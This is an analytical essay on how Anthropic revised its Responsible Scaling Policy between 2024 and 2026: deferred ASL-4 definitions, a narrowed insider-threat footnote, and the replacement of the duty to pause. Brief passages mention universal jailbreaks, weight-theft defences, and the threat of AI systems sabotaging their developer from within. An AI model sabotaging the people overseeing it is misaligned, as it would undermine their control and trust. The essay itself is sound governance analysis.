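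| Version 2.0, October 2024 | Capability thresholds for ASL-4 and an assessment of the model against them | Before deploying a model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold |
| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Any further thresholds that the new safeguards could not handle, and an assessment of the model against them | In parallel with upgrading the safeguards |

Anthropic had already weakened the promise in its October 2024 revision by describing the ASL-4 thresholds as "forthcoming" and tying the assessment to deployment, which comes after training. It did not mention this in the changelog, which it presented as a list of the most notable changes.

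In March 2025, at the end of version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it would no longer commit to having the evaluations for each level ready by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that such a commitment would add needless complexity because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

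The same version tightened the policy elsewhere. It added CBRN-4, a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by helping a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the automation of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration. Anthropic now required at least ASL-4 security for AI R&D-5. Version 2.0 had required only ASL-3 for dramatic acceleration, although Anthropic had expected to need more.

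Less than two months after version 2.1 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

### The dispute over the removal

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. His article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, appeared in Obsolete, his newsletter on AI and capitalism. He pointed out that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

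Lovely later corrected what the article said about disclosure. He still noted that Anthropic's page of past versions did not explicitly flag the removal, but added that a redline linked from that page (a copy marking every change from the previous version) did discuss it. A reader also pointed him to the changelog at the end of version 2.1.

The correction rules out concealment, since Anthropic had published the decision and its reason on the day the revision took effect. But on its web page, where most readers would look first, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds without mentioning the old commitment it replaced. The page linked a redline for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1. The word "quietly" fairly describes the web page's summary, but not the changelog. It fits the earlier weakening in version 2.0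 better, since Anthropic did not list that change at all.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision, version 2.0, had changed what the levels meant. Version 2.0 did redefine an ASL as a set of safeguards, while the term had previously also referred to models. But this answer is hard to reconcile with the March 2025 changelog for version 2.1, which announced that Anthropic had decided not to maintain the promise. Anthropic would have had no need to announce this if the October revision had already ended the promise. The spokesperson also denied that the company could update its commitments at any time, citing the requirement for board approval, but that requirement does not limit when a promise may change.

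Some readers questioned whether the promise had taken effect. A commenter on Obsolete's article, which was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Anthropic had called its ASL-3 measures "precautionary and provisional" and had not found that Claude Opus 4 definitely crossed the threshold. This is a limited defense because the 2023 deadline depended on an ASL-3 evaluation triggering, and Anthropic had designed those evaluations to trigger below the level of real danger. Anthropic could dismiss a trigger as too conservative only by confirming that the model was not close to the next level's risks, which it could not do if it was unable to rule those risks out.

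### Thresholds without consequences

Anthropic's main reply, given to Obsolete after publication, was that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic staff added that before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company had tested it against the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and found it below both.

This answers the suggestion that Anthropic released the model without knowing what to look for next. It also partly meets the 2023 promise on evaluations. Lovely correctly objected that the policy contained no detailed warning-sign evaluations for ASL-4. However, Anthropic had not published detailed weapons tests for ASL-3 in version 1.0 either, so it could reasonably argue that running such tests was enough.

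The reply is weaker on what would happen if a model crossed the next threshold. Specifying AI R&D-4 did not help define ASL-4 because, despite its number, that threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. The relevant threshold was CBRN-4, for which Anthropic wrote only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and would explain what they involved in "a future update". Anthropic gave slightly more detail for AI R&D-5, saying that ASL-4 security would protect the weights against theft by states.

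It is debatable whether the 2023 promise covered safeguards. The detailed versions mention only capabilities and evaluations. The general version commits Anthropic to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and a footnote in the same document explains that an ASL primarily means a set of safety measures. On that wording, naming a dangerous capability defines only part of a level. In the notation of the pause rule, Anthropic had supplied the threshold T but not the standard S, and without S nobody can say whether the safeguards fall short.

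Version 2.1 still required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. But the company could now wait to write the standard until a model was almost at the threshold and it was clear how burdensome a demanding standard would be. The 2023 promise would have required it to commit, at least to the tests, a full level earlier.

Anthropic's stated reason does not justify that delay. Thresholds do not come in neat levels. AI R&D-4, for example, combines an existing security standard with a new kind of safety case. But the company could have dropped the levels and kept the deadline by promising to publish the tests and safeguards for the next threshold in each domain before training a model that reached the current one.

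### Whether the changes avoided a pause

Version 1.0 required a pause when an evaluation triggered, but it set no penalty for a late or poor evaluation. A deadline missed by three days, weak elicitation or an unproven buffer would therefore not have stopped training. Relaxing these rules was indirectly dangerous, because a weaker test might miss a model that should have triggered a pause.

Moving the replication threshold could have avoided a pause more directly, but only if a model had passed half of the 2023 tasks, or equivalents, between October 2024 and May 2025, while ASL-3 containment was unfinished. After May 2025, the old threshold would have required little beyond what Anthropic already had in place. Anthropic said its models were far from the thresholds, which makes an immediate conflict in October 2024 unlikely, but that statement did not cover models trained over the following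 seven months.

Even then, the pause might have been short. In a comment on the May 2024 post, an Anthropic employee wrote that if a model passed one of its early-warning tests, the company would have to either pause until stronger protections were in place or design and run new tests showing that the model was below the real danger level. If Anthropic had been confident that its trigger was too low, it would presumably have chosen new tests.

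The ASL-4 promise is the closest of these cases to an avoided pause, because of its timing and because version 1.0 made the definition a condition of further training. But version 2.1 replaced version 2.0, which required only ASL-4 thresholds and an assessment before deployment. Anthropic had both by the time it released Claude Opus 4. If the 2023 wording had still applied, Anthropic would have lacked written warning-sign evaluations and perhaps an outline of the safeguards. A team already running tests for CBRN-4 could probably have written the evaluations within weeks. The revision removed a duty whose breach could have led to a pause, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have paused.

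The larger drawback of the March revision would come later. In version 1.0 Anthropic guessed that adequate ASL-4 security would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If that was right, a company that waits to define the standard until a model approaches it will face a long pause or a strong temptation to weaken the standard. An early definition would have shown how far behind the protections were while there was still time to catch up, though the company would still have had to build them.

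Lovely wrote in the comments on Obsolete's reposted article that he had come to think a different revision was the more significant retreat. In that revision, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to need.

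## Narrowing the security standard before it applied: May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Eight days earlier it had issued version 2.2 of the RSP, which changed one footnote in the ASL-3 Security Standard. The footnote sets out which insiders Anthropic must stop from stealing model weights, and the new wording excluded those best placed to do so. This is the clearest case of Anthropic loosening a safeguard just before a model had to meet it (lowering S, in the notation of the pause rule).

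### Who left the scope

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights, and it specifies which attackers this covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) included hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic kept both lists in version 2.2 and changed only the footnote attached to "internal employees".

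| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Undefined | Has persistent access, or can request time-limited access, to "systems that process model weights" |
| When Anthropic will improve these protections | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for "higher security levels" |

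The word "or" made the biggest difference. Under the old text, an insider was out of scope only if he was both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Under the new text, an insider is out of scope if he is either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

Anthropic also defined sophistication by access, although the word normally refers to skill. An engineer with no training in espionage counts as a sophisticated insider if her job lets her use the relevant systems. Unlike the old standard, the new one does not cover her copying the weights to sell to a criminal group. It still covers a salesperson without that access who tries the same thing.

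Excluding state-compromised insiders changed less, because Anthropic had already excluded states that target it through "insider compromise". The important change concerns insiders with access who act alone or on behalf of criminals or a rival company.

Version 2.1 covered only "most" insider risk, so Anthropic had never promised to stop every employee. But a company probably can't mitigate most insider risk while ignoring the insiders who have access to the weights.

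The new definitions also overlap. A basic insider does not have access, and a sophisticated insider has it or can request it. An employee who could request access but has not done so fits both definitions.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its website, but it linked a redline and explained its reasons in the changelog, so the dispute is more about the substance and timing of the change than about secrecy.

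### Anthropic's reasons

The day after the activation, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. He welcomed the new protections and credited Anthropic for publishing and explaining its changes, but he found the explanation unconvincing, especially for AI research.

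Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not justify protection against either group of excluded insiders. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. A jailbreak can spread to anyone with an account, while a thief has to run the model on their own hardware or pass the weights on.

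That ranking is plausible for the weapons threshold, and Greenblatt had some sympathy with it. He worried that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that the weights might then spread widely and become more dangerous as people found better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Theft is also harder to reverse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said the company aimed to reinforce its defences against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it has no comparable way to recall stolen weights.

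The same report also weakens Anthropic's argument in its account of theft. A thief could run the model without monitoring or safeguards, and this "persistent and unfettered access" would permit the long harmful exchanges central to the company's threat model. Theft may be less likely than jailbreaking, but it gives the attacker more access, and it becomes relatively more important as jailbreaks become harder to find.

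Anthropic also argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. It gave no figure, and one successful theft could be enough. Greenblatt added that outside attackers commonly hack an insider and use their access. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if many technical employees were out of scope.

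Organised criminals remain in scope, which partly answers this objection. Anthropic still has to stop a gang that hijacks an engineer's account, even though it no longer has to stop the engineer. But the two attacks can be hard for a security system to tell apart because both use valid credentials, so a company that relaxes its defences against the engineer may also weaken them against the gang.

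For AI research, Anthropic said the threats mainly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on theft. This is its weakest argument. AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, required the ASL-3 Security Standard, which was designed to prevent theft. That was an odd requirement if theft hardly mattered at that threshold.

Greenblatt argued that the risk could rise substantially if a less careful or hostile developer stole a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Such a model would also be fast, cheap, and better than people at some narrow tasks, so it could seriously accelerate AI development. Anthropic accepted a version of this concern at the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which required security against theft by states.

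This objection mattered little for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had found to be below AI R&D-4, but it applied to later models. As Greenblatt pointed out, ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the point where ASL-4 begins, including one that falls just short of dramatically accelerating AI progress. He thought Anthropic might not need ASL-4 security until AI was speeding up research about fivefold. What the ASL-3 standard required also remained important after Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still committed to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors did.

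### How many people the exclusion covers

Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights", and Greenblatt could not tell what share of employees had access to them. His first guess was that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a restricted and trusted interface. At an AI company, that could be a large share of the technical staff.

An example with invented numbers shows why the share matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. An attempt succeeds 50% of the time if the employee has access to the relevant systems and 1% otherwise. The number of employees with access is 40 on a narrow reading of the phrase and 400 on a broad one.

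| Invented example | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Employees out of scope | 40 (4%) | 400 (40%) |
| Expected attempts by excluded employees | One in 250 years | One in 25 years |
| Their share of expected successful thefts | 68% | 97% |

If the narrow reading is right, the company can reasonably call the change minor, because it would expect an excluded employee to attempt a theft only once in 250 years. On the broad reading, it would expect an attempt every 25 years, or every two and a half years if the model became valuable enough to make each employee ten times as likely to try.

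The last row is a problem for Anthropic on either reading. Even on the narrow reading, where only 4% of employees are out of scope, those employees account for about two-thirds of the expected successful thefts, because their access makes theft feasible. (The weights are 40 × 0.5 = 20 for the excluded employees and 960 × 0.01 = 9.6 for everyone else.) Anthropic can argue that the total risk from insiders is small, but it would be much harder to argue that the excluded insiders are a small part of that risk.

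In November 2025, Anthropic's staff and outsiders disagreed about whom the footnote covered. In a post that month, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres hosted Claude's weights. The security standard covered corporate espionage teams, and he argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's support, could get at the machines and extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

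Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton added that the May revision addressed the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the revision put this kind of attack out of scope.

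Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic took "insider" to include executives at a cloud provider. He and others had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that under Karnofsky's reading it would cover 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that the exclusion would cover more people inside the company than outside it.

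Karnofsky then explained that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote defines them more broadly, as people with access to systems that process the weights. He had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was "worded the way it is". He said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise it.

The two men also disagreed about the danger. Karnofsky was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough at this level of capability. Habryka considered an attack by a cloud company unlikely but possible, and thought it reasonable for Anthropic to accept the risk if it said so clearly. Another commenter doubted that cloud staff could carry out the theft, because Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged employees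 cannot read customers' data. Habryka thought a capable team with unlimited physical access could still get around such protections.

This exchange makes the word "minor" hard to defend, though it does not establish that Anthropic broke its policy. In May, Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of its employees who might steal a model. By November, its staff were using the same exclusion to answer a complaint about other companies. If an employee could not explain the wording even after asking his colleagues, outsiders had little chance of working out how many people it covered.

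### What ASL-3 security delivered

Anthropic did add substantial protections in May 2025. In its report on the activation, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls, several of which also make theft harder for the insiders it had just excluded from the standard.

Anyone who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. An engineer therefore cannot open and copy the weights without a colleague's approval, although she might still misuse access approved for a legitimate purpose.

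Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. In a hypothetical case, one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to leave at one megabyte per second. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low limits only "over time".

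Other measures blocked unapproved software on employees' devices, required extra review of some code changes and set traps for intruders. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working on security and related areas, near the low end of the 5 to 10% it had expected the standard to need.

Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. In its shorter announcement of the activation, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. To its credit, Anthropic still treated these insiders as a security problem after removing them from the standard. But falling short on that problem would no longer trigger any restriction on training or release.

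### Whether Anthropic could have met the old standard

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, since the company would otherwise have had little reason to change the footnote. If so, it might have been out of compliance before 14 May.

The sequence of events gives this suspicion some support. After releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections in place for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had determined they were necessary. Version 2.1 was then in force for about six weeks, which gave the company time to compare its security with the text. It changed that text only about a week before releasing the new model, and the changelog cites no new test, incident or research finding. Anthropic based its reasons on weapons and AI research thresholds that had been in the policy since October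 2024.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of ASL-3 security that included a structured insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks and the removal of persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. At that time it evidently expected ASL-3 to protect against insiders who could access the weights.

Strict controls on such insiders would also slow research every day. Participants in the discussion of Greenblatt's post mentioned having a second person inspect every command that touches the weights, and cutting offices and data centres off from the internet. A company that found the old standard too burdensome would have had a strong reason to loosen it.

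There are innocent explanations too. Greenblatt himself suggested that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It might have discovered a problem in a late security assessment and restricted access until the revision took effect. Or it might have noticed, while preparing its report on the activation, that "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" was too vague to apply. The vagueness would explain why Anthropic added a definition, but the company could have defined the old exclusion without widening it.

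No public evidence shows that Anthropic failed the old standard. The company has not published an assessment of its security against version 2.1, and it has not disclosed when it concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, the old footnote already applied to the stored weights; otherwise, it reached the conclusion no more than eight days before release.

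Anthropic most likely narrowed the standard because it either fell short of the old one or was not confident it could show that it met it. The difference matters little under the policy, because Anthropic had to make the case that its security was sufficient. But this explanation is an inference from timing and motive. Two-party approval and limits on outgoing data might still have persuaded the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision, that Anthropic was mitigating "most" insider risk.

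Anthropic could not have released Claude Opus 4 with weaker protections, even though it described the activation of ASL-3 as precautionary. The company was being cautious about the model's actual danger, but as it acknowledged in its announcement, ASL-3 was compulsory for any model that it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

One reader of Greenblatt's post defended late changes, arguing that companies often understand a risk better as it approaches, so an unbiased company might rationally lower a standard at the last minute. The reader added that voluntary policies mainly show how companies are thinking and give less assurance than people suppose. Greenblatt replied that outsiders need time to comment on a policy before it applies, and that a company should not normally weaken one substantially just as it takes effect. The reader's defence would be stronger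 if Anthropic had explained what it learned between 31 March, when version 2.1 took effect, and 14 May.

Greenblatt said that temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem "that big of a deal", and that other companies had worse protections for models about as likely to cross the threshold. He was more concerned that outsiders could not check whether a company was complying, and that this would matter much more with future models.

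### What version 2.1 would have required

If Anthropic had kept the old footnote and could not show that it met the standard, version 2.1 would have restricted the release of Claude Opus 4 and the training of later models. Excellent defences against jailbreaks would not have been enough, because the weapons threshold also required the security standard.

The company would first have looked for interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or limiting access to a small, closely supervised group. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only have had to share such a plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The release might then have gone ahead on time, but with slower research.

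If no interim measure had been adequate, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights of Claude Opus 4. The duty to pause training would have applied even to a successor that was no more capable, because Anthropic had set the limit at 1x the effective compute of the model that needed the security standard.

Anthropic could still have sold weaker models. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2 because it judged that the model did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could be so sure of that. Anthropic could also have kept testing Claude Opus 4 to try to show that the model did not need ASL-3.

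Without the revision, Anthropic would therefore have been more likely to restrict its researchers' access to the weights for weeks or months while it built better controls than to pause for a long time. It might also have delayed the release. By changing the footnote, Anthropic avoided having to show that it could protect the weights from the employees who worked most closely with them.

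## Replacing the duty to pause: February 2026

The revisions of 2024 and 2025 changed tests, deadlines and a security standard, but Anthropic still had to stop if its protections fell short. On 24 February 2026 it removed that general duty. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, requires the company to delay its work only in a few situations that depend on its competitors. In the notation of the pause rule, Anthropic kept thresholds (T), turned most of the stricter standards (S) into advice for the whole industry, and deleted the consequence.

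### From requirements to recommendations

Version 2.2 of the policy gave one list of required safeguards for each threshold, and version 3.0 gives two. The first list covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second covers the measures Anthropic believes every leading developer should take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

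The table shows what happened to the requirements that Anthropic had not yet had to meet.

| Capability | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Advice to the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping expert teams build far worse chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security standards, expected but not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | A strong argument that such teams gain no significant help; probably security near RAND Level 4 |
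| Automating an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, close monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering states, insiders and the models' own goals; probably security near RAND Level 4 |

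RAND, an American research institute, ranks protections for model weights on a five-level scale. Level 4 is what Anthropic previously called ASL-4 security, according to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Version 3.0 described a safer industry than the earlier versions had, but it bound Anthropic to less. Some of its recommendations were stricter than anything in those versions. At the AI research threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue that its models would not make it much easier for a malicious insider to cause a catastrophe, even one with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded engineers with access to the weights from the threats its security standard had to protect against.

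Under version 2.2, Anthropic could go ahead only if safeguards brought risk down to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to explain in a Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore find that a risk is high and still proceed, although they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their argument relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

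To keep some pressure on its staff, Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals it described as "not hard commitments". The early results are good. By 2 April Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on extreme security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months before the target date. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them, and the company had been only moderately confident of success. Public goals can evidently motivate difficult work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose these goals partly because it thought it could achieve them, so they are a poor guide to what it will do when a necessary safeguard is out of reach.

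### The requirements that lay ahead

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing two of the old thresholds within about two years. These were CBRN-4, which covered help to state weapons programmes, and AI R&D-5, which covered dramatic acceleration of AI research. Both pointed to ASL-4 protections, including security against attacks by states.

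Anthropic called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" when it issued version 2.2. When it announced version 3.0, it wrote that the higher-level safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's Level 5 as an example, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that level currently impossible and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

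This example is weaker than it looks because version 2.2 did not require Level 5. Its stated minimum for AI R&D-5 was ASL-4 security, equivalent to Level 4, although Anthropic had warned that it might need more. More relevantly, Karnofsky saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of other work that the effect would be similar. He thought slowing down in this way would be a bad idea for Anthropic.

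In February 2026, the person leading the rewrite expected the existing policy to require a long pause, or something close to one, and wanted to remove the requirement for that reason. Outsiders cannot easily check that forecast, but it sets this revision apart from the earlier ones, none of which clearly prevented a long pause.

The old duty to pause was less explicit above ASL-3 than at ASL-3. Version 2.2 gave detailed instructions for restricting a model only when Anthropic failed to meet the ASL-3 standards. Beyond that, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the next thresholds, and included no procedure for a model that wasn't. A duty to stop still followed from the policy's stated purpose of avoiding training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

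Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the duty to pause and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Deleting the duty openly was more candid. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay published on 1 April 2026. He thought it was better to break a commitment officially than to change the policy quietly just before a release.

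### Why the change came in February

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

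This resembles the sequence of May 2025, but the immediate consequences were smaller. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out AI R&D-4, the only new requirement would have been the written case about misaligned goals, because ASL-3 security was already active. The sabotage report already covered part of that case. Anthropic would have had more trouble showing that its next models were far enough below AI R&D-5, because its test results were already less decisive.

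Anthropic had a similar problem in biology, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

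Anthropic had foreseen this kind of uncertainty in a footnote to version 2.2, which described a possibly long period in which a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the danger. Under the policy, Anthropic would apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Ambiguity was therefore a poor reason to say the rule could not work, although it supported Anthropic's complaint that uncertain results had failed to persuade governments and other companies to act.

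Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so the announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. Mowshowitz quotes another employee, Drake Thomas, who recalled that staff could see early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025 and had wide access to a near-final approach for at least three months before publication. Given these dates, the change is also unlikely to have originated in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* gives as background.

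The long preparation is evidence of care, but it also raises a problem of candour. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the spring of 2025, after these discussions had begun, and both still presented the policy as a public commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards. The changes were only an internal proposal at that point, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the final ones only "very recently". But people outside the company were relying on a promise that some of the people responsible for it already wanted to abandon.

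Anthropic justified the change by describing a future in which one developer pauses while others press ahead with weak protections. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

The footnote on competitors in version 2.2 already let Anthropic avoid a pause that competitors had made pointless. Version 3.0 also lets it proceed before any competitor has behaved recklessly, including when its own model is the first to cross a threshold. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline: Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if others fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

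Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and kept it in reserve until it needed the exception. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to act early. Staff needed to know whether to work toward the achievable goals in the Roadmap or toward whatever would make the risk very low, and he thought the two were incompatible. That is a good reason to change how Anthropic sets priorities, but a weaker reason to give up the duty to stop, because the conditions that were supposed to make stopping harmful had not yet appeared.

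### The case for the rewrite

Defenders of version 3.0 point out that Anthropic always said the policy would change. Karnofsky also argued that people should expect an entirely new kind of risk framework to change fundamentally, as other projects he had worked on did. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. By his account, the core aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks, but not to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. METR's original proposal suggested that companies include an escape clause.

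This supports Karnofsky's claim to have been consistent, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic promised. He was not at the company when it wrote version 1.0, which allowed loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic introduced the broader exception relating to competitors a year later.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives is more persuasive because it draws on experience of running the policy. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop for years, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. He said that Risk Reports written under the old rules would have been under constant pressure to find either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient. A report that would not force a pause can be more honest about a high risk.

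He also thought the policy had worked best when its targets were difficult but possible. The ASL-3 deployment standard made departments with different priorities cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, and he believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP. The security standard had mixed results, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. He thought the goals for the next level distorted planning because they were so far out of reach.

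These points justify removing requirements that Anthropic cannot meet, but they do not explain why it also removed the penalty for failing to meet requirements that it can. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and in version 3.0 it promised to maintain those protections whatever its competitors did. It could also have promised to suspend a model, or stop training stronger ones, if it let the protections lapse, but it did not. GovAI notes that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even these unilateral commitments.

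The broadest defence is that a lone pause could raise the total risk. In a TIME interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". A lone pause would remove the risk that Anthropic's own work adds to the world, but it could add risk through lost safety research, less influence over governments and a less careful company in the lead. The total rises only if the added risk is greater than the risk removed.

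Anthropic gave reasons to think that *b* is substantial, but in presenting version 3.0 it did not estimate either quantity. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's position in the race. Releasing a model adds relatively little danger when several rivals have equally capable ones, but it may add a new danger when Anthropic's model is the most capable. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the spring of 2026. Version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to obtain in a close race.

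Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. In the political climate of 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals attract staff and investment. He thought a company in a strong position would be more credible when it asked everyone to slow down. Williams and Freund of GovAI saw more value in an expensive pause, because they thought it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. Both views are forecasts of how politicians and competitors would behave, and neither side could point to a precedent because Anthropic had never paused under the policy.

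### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Many critics of version 3.0 agreed that Anthropic should not follow a bad rule just because it had published it. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned the company's security in November 2025, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He still regarded the change as a broken promise and thought the company should be held accountable for it. Mowshowitz took much the same view.

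Their evidence comes largely from what employees said. Habryka reported that staff told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses resisting the Sirens. Some also told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. These conversations were private, so others cannot check the wording, but they concern the requirement that Anthropic gave up.

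When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called the criticism "exceedingly lazy" and quoted the commitment from version 1.0. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of the exchange, since the complaint was about clarity. But Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which makes sense only if he expected them to still be in force when following them meant pausing.

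Thomas supported version 3.0 and thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example for Habryka to choose. But he agreed that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thought made sense. He said this was poor judgement that deserved criticism, and that he was among those who had acted poorly.

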